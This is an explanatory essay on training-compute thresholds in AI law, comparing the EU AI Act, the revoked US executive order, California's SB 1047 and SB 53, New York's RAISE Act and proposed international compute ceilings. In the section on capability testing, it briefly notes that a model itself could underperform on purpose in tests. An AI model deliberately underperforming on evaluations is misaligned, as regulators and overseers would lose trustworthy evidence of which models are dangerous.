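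Pistillo and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that developers and governments that study an ability at the frontier can prepare safety practices and defences before it spreads. On this view, a compute threshold is an early warning. If officials learn that a new model can find flaws in a common kind of software, they have perhaps a year to get them repaired. The warning is useful only if somebody acts on it in that time, and some dangers can't be dealt with in a year.

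A training compute threshold also misses what a model can do with more inference compute. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 1% of its attempts. A user who lets it try 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent, even though the training compute hasn't changed. If the model has 100 billion parameters and its answers are 1,000 tokens long, each attempt takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP. All 300 take about 6 × 10^16 FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of the European threshold. The user still has to recognise a successful attempt, which is easy if the answer is a program that either runs or crashes but hard if it is a plan that nobody can test.

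In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that a model that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer might need only 10^24 training FLOP to reach a capability that takes 10^26 in a model that answers once. He doesn't report a measured case. He surveyed the European, American and British rules and found that none bases a duty on inference compute. He still considers training compute a useful first screen.

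Software around the model has a similar effect. In their joint post, Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers cite Claude Code, a product that makes Anthropic's Claude a much better programmer by giving it tools, without further training.

Heim and Koessler propose leaving a margin for all such improvements. They cite research estimating that many post-training methods improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If officials are worried about what a model without such improvements can do at 10^26 FLOP, and later improvements might be equivalent to 20 times more compute, they can set the threshold at 5 × 10^24 FLOP. In 2024, Heim and Koessler doubted that such improvements would let a model skip several generations of scaling. They also noted that some methods work better on larger models, which would keep those models ahead. However, the margin has to be big enough,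 and a threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would still have missed R1 and Kimi K2.

Counting inference compute directly would be difficult. Pistillo and colleagues point out that developers rarely publish the data, and that researchers know less about how inference compute affects capability than about how training compute does. Total inference compute also depends on how widely a model is used, as well as on how much compute each run takes. A harmless but popular chatbot may use far more compute in a year than its training did, while a criminal needs only one long run to do harm.

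### How fast training gets more efficient

Even if developers changed nothing else, better training methods would make any fixed threshold less effective over time by raising algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given amount of training compute produces. Pistillo and colleagues cite research that better methods are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. Other estimates put the gain at about threefold a year, and some as high as sixfold.

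These rates sound similar but soon lead to very different results. The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today:

| Years from now | Gain of 2.5 times a year | Threefold gain | Sixfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

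Over three years, the compute needed to match a model falls by a factor of 27 under the threefold estimate and 216 under the sixfold estimate. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024, and they cite research that the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Together, these trends would reduce the chip rental cost of matching that model after three years to roughly $96,000 at the threefold rate and $12,000 at the sixfold rate. Staff, data and failed experiments would cost extra, but many more people could afford to match the model than in 2024.

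Heim and Koessler describe why regulators may not want to lower the threshold every year to track a fixed level of capability. A falling threshold reaches start-ups and university groups, which find compliance harder, and gives officials many more models to check. Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise the threshold, since tests may show that models of a certain size are safe, or society may get better at defending itself. They therefore treat the efficiency rate as the fastest pace at which a threshold might have to fall, and leave the actual pace to judgment.

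Critics add that a threshold encourages the efficiency gains that undermine it. According to Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, developers who want to avoid scrutiny have one more reason to find ways of using less compute. Heim and Koessler distinguish this from evasion, because a developer who cuts compute with existing methods gets a weaker model, and better methods are ordinary progress. The distinction is fair to developers, but it does little to address a regulator's concern about capable models below the threshold. The added incentive is probably small, because saving money is already reason enough to use less compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a tenfold cut in pre-training saves $180 million.

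A threshold could instead account for efficiency gains by using "effective compute", the amount of compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with the methods of some earlier year. Economists similarly restate wages in the prices of a base year. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP and methods three years newer than the base year. The model counts as 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP if efficiency grows threefold each year and 2.2 × 10^27 if it grows sixfold, so the choice of estimate changes the result by a factor of eight. Heim and Koessler think companies can use effective compute for their own safety decisions, since companies know their own methods, but advise regulators against it for now.

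### Calculating the total

Plain training compute is easy to calculate by comparison, as its defenders say. But Hooker objected in 2024 that the rules left too much open about what to include. She asked how to treat a model that combines several separately trained ones, or a model that one company trains and another trains further.

Heim and Koessler thought the details were not critical because the compute used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a twofold difference equals only six months of growth. The European Commission has since answered some of Hooker's questions in its guidelines, but newer training methods have led to disputes over much larger factors.

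In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". Training compute describes the student poorly, whether or not officials include the teacher's. The joint post by Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and a student with 5 × 10^24. The student is at half the European threshold if officials count only its own training, but at 2.05 × 10^26, above every threshold in use, if they add the teacher's. Any other student of the same teacher would also be above every threshold, however weak it was.

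The post's other examples include reward models, which score a model's attempts during reasoning training and need compute that existing rules largely leave out. Another is artificial training text, which for Microsoft's phi-4 model took compute equal to about a quarter of the pre-training budget to generate. Officials could count all of this compute, but researchers don't know how much each use contributes to capability, so a more complete total would not necessarily be a better proxy.

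Defenders can still argue that the alternatives are worse. Testing a model for dangerous abilities measures something much closer to the risk, but testers disagree about the method. Heim and Koessler mention three competing benchmarks for mathematics alone. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a score, and a test may miss a dangerous ability that the model has. A developer, or conceivably the model itself, could also underperform on purpose. Thorough testing is expensive, so both papers propose reserving it for the models that the compute threshold selects.

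### Knowing early and checking from outside

Regulators can also apply a compute threshold earlier than a capability test, which needs a model to test. Large training runs occupy tens of thousands of chips, so developers plan them in detail and know in advance roughly how much compute they will use. A government can therefore require protection against theft during training. If it waited for test results, someone might steal the model first.

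Reasoning training makes early estimates of training compute less reliable. A developer may plan for 8 × 10^24 FLOP, find that the model is still improving, and continue past 10^25. Other companies may also keep training an open model after its release. A rule can handle the first case by requiring a new notice when the plan changes. The second is harder because the original developer may never learn of the additional training. Heim and Koessler prefer not to require a new count for every modified version because there would be too many versions.

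An early compute figure also doesn't show what the model will be able to do. A developer can announce in March that a run will reach 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but can't find out whether the model can help with a cyberattack until it is trained. The announcement still gives officials an early reason to prepare.

Companies that rent out computing already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that regulators could check training compute by estimating the number of operations from these records, whereas checking capability tests may require access to the model itself.

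However, billing records show only a customer's total compute, not how much went into each model. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100 chips for 90 days and runs them at 40% of their peak speed, performing about 6 × 10^25 operations. If this was a single training run, the model is at six times the European threshold. If the customer ran ten equal experiments, each took 6 × 10^24 operations and none of the models crosses it. An inspector can use the records to calculate the most compute a model could have used, but needs to know more about the work to determine how much it did use. Splitting compute among experiments isn't rare. Epoch AI cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, with the rest used for final training runs and for serving users.

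Hooker adds that it may be impossible to trace training that many participants share across their own machines. Both papers accept that some developers will try to keep a model's official compute total low. Pistillo and colleagues suggest monitoring large compute users even below the threshold, and using further criteria so that a low total alone doesn't exempt a model. They warn that computing can move to countries with weaker rules, which no government can prevent alone.

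### How many models will cross

Finally, defenders argue that a high threshold affects only a few rich companies. This was clearly true in 2024. Heim and Koessler counted one model available in Europe that its developer had reported as above 10^25 FLOP, and a handful of others that were probably above it. At the rental prices they assumed, 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. Start-ups and universities rarely spend that much on one model.

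It is unlikely to stay true. Pistillo and colleagues point out that in 2017 only two models had exceeded 10^23 FLOP, and that by the time they wrote more than 200 had. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts the same kind of growth at higher levels. It projects how much compute developers will devote to training each year, then divides that amount among large and small models in roughly the proportions of earlier years. The totals by the end of 2028 are:

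| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

In the forecast, the number of new models above each threshold also rises every year. A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose the largest model in the first year takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the next takes half as much, the next half of that, and so on. Three models are then at or above 10^25 FLOP. If each year's new models use four times as much compute as the previous year's, with their relative sizes unchanged, five new models reach that threshold in the second year and seven in the third, for a total of 15 over the three years.

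The ranges are wide, and the forecast dates from April 2025, before GPT-5. Epoch AI noted later that year that most of the best models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. The count may be lower than forecast if developers keep making their best models smaller than they could, or higher if officials count more of the compute used for distillation and for generating synthetic text.

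The defenders' claim is also about companies, while the figure of 165 counts models, which might come from 15 companies or from 80. Fifteen companies with 11 models each could reuse much of their compliance work from one model to the next, whereas 80 companies would have only about two models each and would include many that have never dealt with a regulator. Officials would have a lot of models to examine in either case.

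### Thresholds that move with the largest run

Officials could keep the number of covered models down by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considers a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run. Its median forecast is that the rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with little growth. In the invented example, the same rule covers four models every year.

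A relative threshold keeps the workload steady, but it can also stop covering models for reasons unrelated to their safety. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest training run. If that run used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^25, and a company's model trained with 5 × 10^25 is covered. If a rival then trains a model with 10^27, the threshold rises to 10^26 and the first company's model is no longer covered, although it is as dangerous as before. The rule also requires someone to know the size of the largest run, which the public currently doesn't.

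Efficiency gains make this worse over time. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a relative threshold is 64 times higher after three years. If efficiency also triples each year, developers can by then match a model that was at the original threshold with 1/27 of the compute. The new model's training compute is therefore more than 1,700 times below the new threshold.

Letting the threshold rise with the largest training run makes sense if officials want to find abilities that nobody has seen before, since those are most likely to appear in the largest models. But it is a serious flaw if they worry about a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a weapon, which doesn't become safer when somebody trains a larger model. Export officials faced the same choice between staying ahead of China and denying it a fixed capability. Heim and Koessler would let regulators adjust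 even an automatic threshold by hand, so that it doesn't depend only on the largest run.

Hooker proposes a different kind of moving threshold. Officials would examine the top 5% to 10% of models released each year, much as the European Union sets its poverty line at 60% of median income. She expects this to give them a predictable number of models, but the number would change with the number of releases. The top 5% is ten models if 200 are released in a year, and 50 if 1,000 are. A wave of small, harmless releases would also bring more of the larger models under examination.

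She would rank models by an index that combines compute with other measures. These could include tests for the dangers that governments most fear and a measure of general performance, and officials could change the mix as their concerns changed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, supports part of this idea. It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises lawmakers to let officials replace the metric as well as adjust the threshold, as American export officials did in 2006, 2022 and 2023.

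An index would cover a model like R1 if it did well enough on the tests, whatever its training compute. But officials would have to test every candidate before ranking it, so they would lose the easy first screening and early notice that a compute threshold provides. They would also have to choose the index's weights, which Hooker does not supply. Developers would have more reason to dispute those weights than the Wassenaar governments had in 2006, because their own models would be scored.

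## How AI laws combine compute with other tests

Lawmakers have kept a training compute threshold and combined it with other tests, such as a company's revenue, a model's number of users or the judgment of officials. No AI law in force ranks models by an index like Hooker's. The main compute thresholds are all 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The laws vary much more in how they combine compute with the other tests, and the combination often determines whether a company has any duties.

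Suppose 12 models exceed a compute threshold, 20 have more than ten million users, and five of these meet both tests. A law that covers models meeting either test covers 27, and a law that requires both covers five. The "or" law will miss fewer dangerous models but burden more harmless ones. The "and" law is easier to escape because a developer only has to stay under one threshold. Nvidia got around the two-part chip test of 2022 this way, by slowing only the connections between chips.

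### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of "general-purpose" models, and heavier duties if those models have "systemic risk". The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can do competently, which a small company may find hard to judge. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore give a rule of thumb that a model probably qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

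A weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP fails this test because it generates none of those things, and a text model trained with 10^22 FLOP fails because it used too little compute. The rule has exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model can qualify below the threshold. The guidelines don't bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

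The Act's preamble mentions a different metric, a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. The Commission preferred compute because it combines model size with the amount of training data. The choice changes which models qualify. Of two small models in the Commission's examples, the one with 600 million parameters was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and the one with 3.8 billion was trained with less. A threshold of a billion parameters would instead include the larger model and exclude the smaller one.

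Developers of general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. If a model has systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

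The duties can therefore begin before anyone has tested the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the compute before the main training run starts. A developer that plans to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission yet, but it must keep tracking its compute and give notice if a change of plan will take the model over the threshold.

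### Contesting the presumption

When it submits its notification, a developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer has to supply the evidence. It can use benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training hasn't ended, to show that the model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission also considers how far the model is above the threshold, so the case should be easier to make for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP than for one trained with 9 × 10^25.

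The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as evidence that a model lacks systemic risk. If a model can help with a cyberattack but a filter blocks such requests, the Commission still classifies it as a model with systemic risk and treats the filter as one way of managing that risk. The duties continue while the Commission considers the developer's argument. If it agrees, they end when the developer learns of the decision, so the developer of a wrongly classified model has to do some compliance work, but the model isn't kept off the market permanently.

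The fixed compute threshold is a proxy for a capability standard, "most advanced", that the Commission expects to change as models improve. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and was at the frontier in 2023, but the developer of an equally capable model in 2026 could probably show that the model was well behind the frontier. A changing standard keeps the heavier duties on the leading models, but it also lets a model escape those duties when its competitors improve, as a threshold tied to the largest training run would.

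### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must take account of seven criteria, which SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024) reprints from the Act. In plainer words, they are:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or estimates of the cost, time or energy that training took
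- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomously the model works and what tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users have access
- the number of registered end users

This is a checklist without weights, like the League's questionnaire of 1925, but a single authority applies it. The first three criteria largely measure the same thing, since training compute depends on the other two. A model well below 10^25 FLOP will usually be modest on all three, so the authority has to justify designating it on the remaining criteria.

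Benchmark results could justify designating capable models that needed little training compute, such as R1 and Kimi K2, or models that perform well because they reason for a long time on each question. This criterion is the closest the European Act comes to a rule on inference compute.

It is less clear whether popularity is enough. If a mediocre chatbot had an enormous number of users, the Commission could argue that impact alone is sufficient, because Article 51 refers to "capabilities or an impact". The developer could reply that the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which its chatbot lacks. The list does not specify how many end users a model must have before the Commission should act.

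Designation also depends on officials noticing the model, since a developer below 10^25 FLOP generally has no duty to notify them. If they designate the model, the developer's duties start when it learns of the decision. After six months the developer can ask for a reassessment, but it must give new reasons.

### Whether to raise the European threshold

Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a secondary law that takes less time than amending the AI Act. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes second-hand an internal note from early 2026 that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year and gave the systemic-risk criteria a lower priority. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold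 a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

The Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026, after that summer's amendments, still sets the threshold at 10^25. No delegated act seems to have changed it by late 2026.

If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, the Commission could still designate models between 10^25 and 10^26, but it would have to act first. At present, the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission and prove that the model is behind the frontier. With the higher threshold, the Commission would have to find each such model, gather the evidence and defend its decision.

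### The federal order and California's vetoed bill

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report their training plans, security measures and test results to the federal government. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. It also covered the owners of very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and by autumn 2026 Congress had not replaced it with a statute.

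Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill in September 2025 that uses the same threshold of 10^26. It would impose a much heavier requirement, barring developers from deploying a model above the threshold unless they take part in a federal testing programme.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed for 2024, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so the cost condition was harder to meet. A developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million.

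That number would have grown as computing became cheaper. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every 2.1 years, $100 million would buy 2.9 × 10^26 operations after 2.1 years and 5.7 × 10^26 after 4.2 years. The legislature had in effect written a compute threshold that would rise automatically, whether or not larger models proved safe.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a system, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The bill could therefore burden a large model doing harmless work.

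### The California expert report

The same month, Newsom asked three academics to lead the work on what became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Published in June 2025, it sorts thresholds by what they measure:

| What the threshold measures | Example | When a developer knows the figure |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Before training |
| The cost of making the model | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate |
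| The model | Score on a test of hacking ability | After training |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | After release |

The report advises choosing a metric that fits the law's aim. A law meant to spare start-ups can exempt small companies, while a law meant to prevent misuse should be based on what models can do. The report advises against using training compute alone and suggests that it may work best as an easily applied first filter. Besides the usual objections, it notes that models for different kinds of data need very different amounts of compute, so one threshold can't suit them all.

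They are also wary of the usual measures of a company's size. DeepSeek built an influential model as a small company, and even OpenAI and Anthropic have relatively few employees. A threshold based on size could miss such companies while covering a huge company in another industry that was only trying out AI.

Letting companies decide whether a law applies to them may also weaken compliance. Companies made that decision under an earlier AI rule in New York, and few of them complied.

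### Revenue as a second condition

Newsom signed a new bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. As the law firm ZwillGen explains, some duties apply to all these companies and others only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

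Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases such a model, and must report critical safety incidents. The larger ones must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send summaries of their own risk assessments to the state. The statute, reprinted in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk partly by numbers, as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

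Revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is. The revenue test is included because a company earning $500 million can afford the paperwork. The law has to require both revenue and compute, because if either were enough, it would also cover large companies in other industries, such as supermarket chains. Requiring both addresses the expert report's concern about those companies, but not the concern about small companies with powerful models, which have only the lighter duties.

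Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, which ignores small, specialised models just as completely. His decisions to veto the first bill and sign the second are easier to reconcile given what each demands of developers. SB 1047 would have required them to be able to shut a model down completely, and would have barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so a crude threshold does less damage.

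The law's revenue test includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a rich parent company can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. But the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a start-up that earns $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 has only the lighter duties until 2028.

New York adopted nearly the same design after first trying another. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, its RAISE Act at first combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a compute cost above $100 million, as SB 1047 had. According to JD Supra, the act also covered smaller models distilled from larger ones at a compute cost above $5 million. Its duties applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

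The distillation clause covered models that a compute threshold alone would miss. Training a student model with 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $7 million at 2024 prices, so a big developer would have had duties for that model even though its training compute was only a tenth of the usual threshold. The final version follows California's definition of a covered model, which has no distillation clause.

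Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how the 2026 amendment replaced total compute spending with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The new test picks out different companies:

- A start-up that has spent $400 million on frontier models and sold almost nothing was a large developer under the first version, but now has only the lighter duties.
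- A firm earning $2 billion that spent $80 million on its only frontier model was outside the first version. If the model took more than 10^26 operations, the firm now has all the duties.

The start-up may well have the more dangerous model, since it has spent five times as much on training. The amendment makes sense mainly as a way to give companies the same rules in both states.

Companies that only build applications on other developers' models are exempt, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new state office will be able to make rules under it, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois legislators have worked on a similar law. The California report mentions a 2025 Illinois bill that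 called for published safety protocols and yearly outside audits.

### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan went further in 2025 and proposed regulating the company instead of the model, with the company's total spending on AI research as a possible trigger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper on outside audits to which both contributed, provides much of the argument for this approach. A company can cause harm with a model it never releases, for example by using it carelessly in its own work or letting someone steal it. Whether this happens depends on the company's security and decisions as well as on the model, so testing each model separately can be misleading.

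A company-wide trigger also avoids some disputes about counting compute. A developer that trains ten models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but none of the models crosses the European threshold. SB 53 has a similar gap, because its release reports are tied to individual models. If GPT-5 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, OpenAI could have released it under SB 53 without a report, even though GPT-4.5 had already made the company a frontier developer.

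Some small companies make important models, so a spending threshold high enough to spare start-ups might have missed DeepSeek. A law would also have to define spending on AI research, and companies that make chips, sell advertising and train models could divide their budgets in many ways, as governments did with their military budgets in the 1920s.

A company-wide rule suits duties that a company performs once for all its models, such as protecting its data centres and whistleblowers. Officials would still need a way to choose which models to test, and they can use compute for this whether or not the rule covers the developer.

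### Capability tests as the second stage

The usual proposal is to select models by compute and then test what they can do. European law comes closest to this, because a developer can use test results to rebut the compute-based presumption. SB 53 has no equivalent. Its duties apply to developers above 10^26 operations and not to those below, even if tests show that a model above the threshold is weak or one below it is dangerous.

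Critics object that tests come too late, since by then a thief may have copied the model or the developer may have trained it on dangerous data. The objection is strongest when a developer has no duties until its model fails a test. Under the European presumption, the developer has duties before any test and a good result can only remove them, so a late test mainly makes the developer wait longer for that relief. Late tests are a bigger problem when the Commission uses its power to designate models below the threshold, because the developers of those models have no systemic-risk duties while officials gather evidence.

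Test results also depend on who does the testing. A developer knows its model best but benefits from a reassuring result. The California report raises the question of which evaluations are reliable enough to use in law, and suggests learning from the pre-release tests run by the American and British government institutes.

Government testers are scarce, however. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models on 2 August 2026. If 40 models crossed the threshold in a year and the unit did nothing else, it could spend just under 11 months of one person's time on each. That might be enough to check a developer's own tests, but probably not to design and run a full set of new ones for every model.

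Private auditors could add capacity, but they may depend on the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and the industry. They also define four levels of assurance, the highest of which could rule out serious deception by the company, but they think the top two are not yet feasible. Even the result of an honest audit may be out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. A law that releases a developer after one good test therefore needs a way to reopen that decision, as the European rules allow when the facts change substantially.

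### Three developers under six laws

The three hypothetical developers below illustrate how the words connecting a law's tests, such as "and" and "or", affect who is covered. All three make text models and offer them in the EU, California and New York. Compute costs are based on 2024 rental prices.

- Wren is a small firm whose model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of $14 million.
- Heron earns $2 billion a year, and its model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of $210 million.
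- Starling's model took only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, at a cost of $3.5 million, but has 50 million registered users.

| Law | Wren | Heron | Starling |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Yes, unless it rebuts the presumption | Yes, unless it rebuts the presumption | Only if the Commission designates it |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | No | Yes | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No | Yes | No |
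| SB 53 (in force) | No | All duties | No |
| RAISE Act, first version (replaced) | No | Yes | No |
| RAISE Act, final version (from January 2027) | No | All duties | No |

Wren is the only developer whose coverage depends on whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Its model's training compute falls between the two, so the EU covers it, though Wren might still avoid coverage by showing that the model is behind the frontier. If Wren had trained the model mainly on biological sequences, the executive order would have covered it too, because the order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for such models.

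All of these laws and bills cover Heron, but for different reasons. If its revenue fell to $200 million, it would have only the lighter duties under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, because their full duties apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue tests. Its position would not change under the EU rules, or under SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, which tested spending rather than revenue. If computing instead cost a third as much, the same training run would cost $70 million. Heron would then fall outside SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, even though its model would be just as capable, but it would keep all its duties under SB 53.

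Starling has systemic-risk duties only if the Commission designates it under the alternative test in Article 51, and the size of its audience may not be enough for that. No American law in the table has a similar clause. California would have to lower its compute threshold more than twentyfold to cover Starling by that change alone, and the lower threshold would also cover many models with hardly any users.

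## Compute ceilings in proposed international agreements

Developers may exceed any of the compute thresholds now in force in Europe and the United States if they accept the resulting duties. Some proposed international agreements would instead cap training compute, and each state would promise that nobody on its territory trains a model above the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the enforceability of eight proposals. Four of them focus on how to verify compliance and do not specify a cap.

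The other four name thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" for large training runs. The other two are *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025).

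| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Cluster speed banned above (FLOP per second) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | None | 1.6 × 10^16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |

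Whether 10^25 counts as a ban is debatable. Al Ramiah and colleagues give it as an example of an "initial ceiling" that brings closer scrutiny when a developer crosses it, which describes a trigger rather than a ban. But their pause button is meant to stop training above some threshold, and Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so he should know what the figure was for.

The speed limits support the limits on total compute by making forbidden runs take longer. A cluster running at 10^19 operations a second, about as fast as 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, would need more than three years to reach 10^27 operations. At Aguirre's limit of 10^20 operations a second, it would need less than four months. Miotti's speed limit would therefore make a forbidden run impractically slow, while Aguirre's would mainly give other governments a few months to notice it.

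### Why the ceilings differ a thousandfold

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they think nobody can confidently predict that before training. Because they expect that too high a ceiling would do enormous harm, they set their compute ceiling slightly below what was used to train models near the frontier in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The margin allows for better training methods, which could make models more capable with the same compute. They describe all their numbers as guesses.

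Koopmanschap and Barten list the two ceilings of 10^27 FLOP without the reasoning behind them. Both are above the compute used for known models. GPT-4.5, at an estimated 2 × 10^26 FLOP for pre-training, would have needed a licence, but its developer could have used almost five times as much compute before reaching the ban. The ceiling would still limit future growth. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites a projection that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 200 times the ceiling, will be possible by 2030.

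The choice of ceiling also determines who a ban would affect. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^24 FLOP cost about $700,000 and 10^27 about $700 million. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would affect many start-ups and some universities, while a ban at 10^27 would affect only a few of the richest companies.

A thousandfold difference in compute matters less if training methods keep improving. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow rate, developers would need a little over six years to do with 10^24 FLOP what now takes 10^27, and at the fast rate about 20 months. Two governments that agree on which models are dangerous could therefore still want very different ceilings if they expect different rates of progress.

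### What the MIRI draft bans and permits

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the Scher draft as one example of an agreement, but the draft's articles are detailed enough to show what a ceiling between states would involve. They divide training runs as follows:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report and written approval |
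| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions |

A training run in the middle compute band needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who must be present at the training site. The developer must submit all its training code and data with an estimate of the run's compute, and may use only techniques on an approved list. A new international office, the Coalition Technical Body, can ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

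The same office can exempt activities that its director considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10^24. It can also exempt safety evaluations. The draft therefore combines a cap with a licence and allows discretion both above and below the cap.

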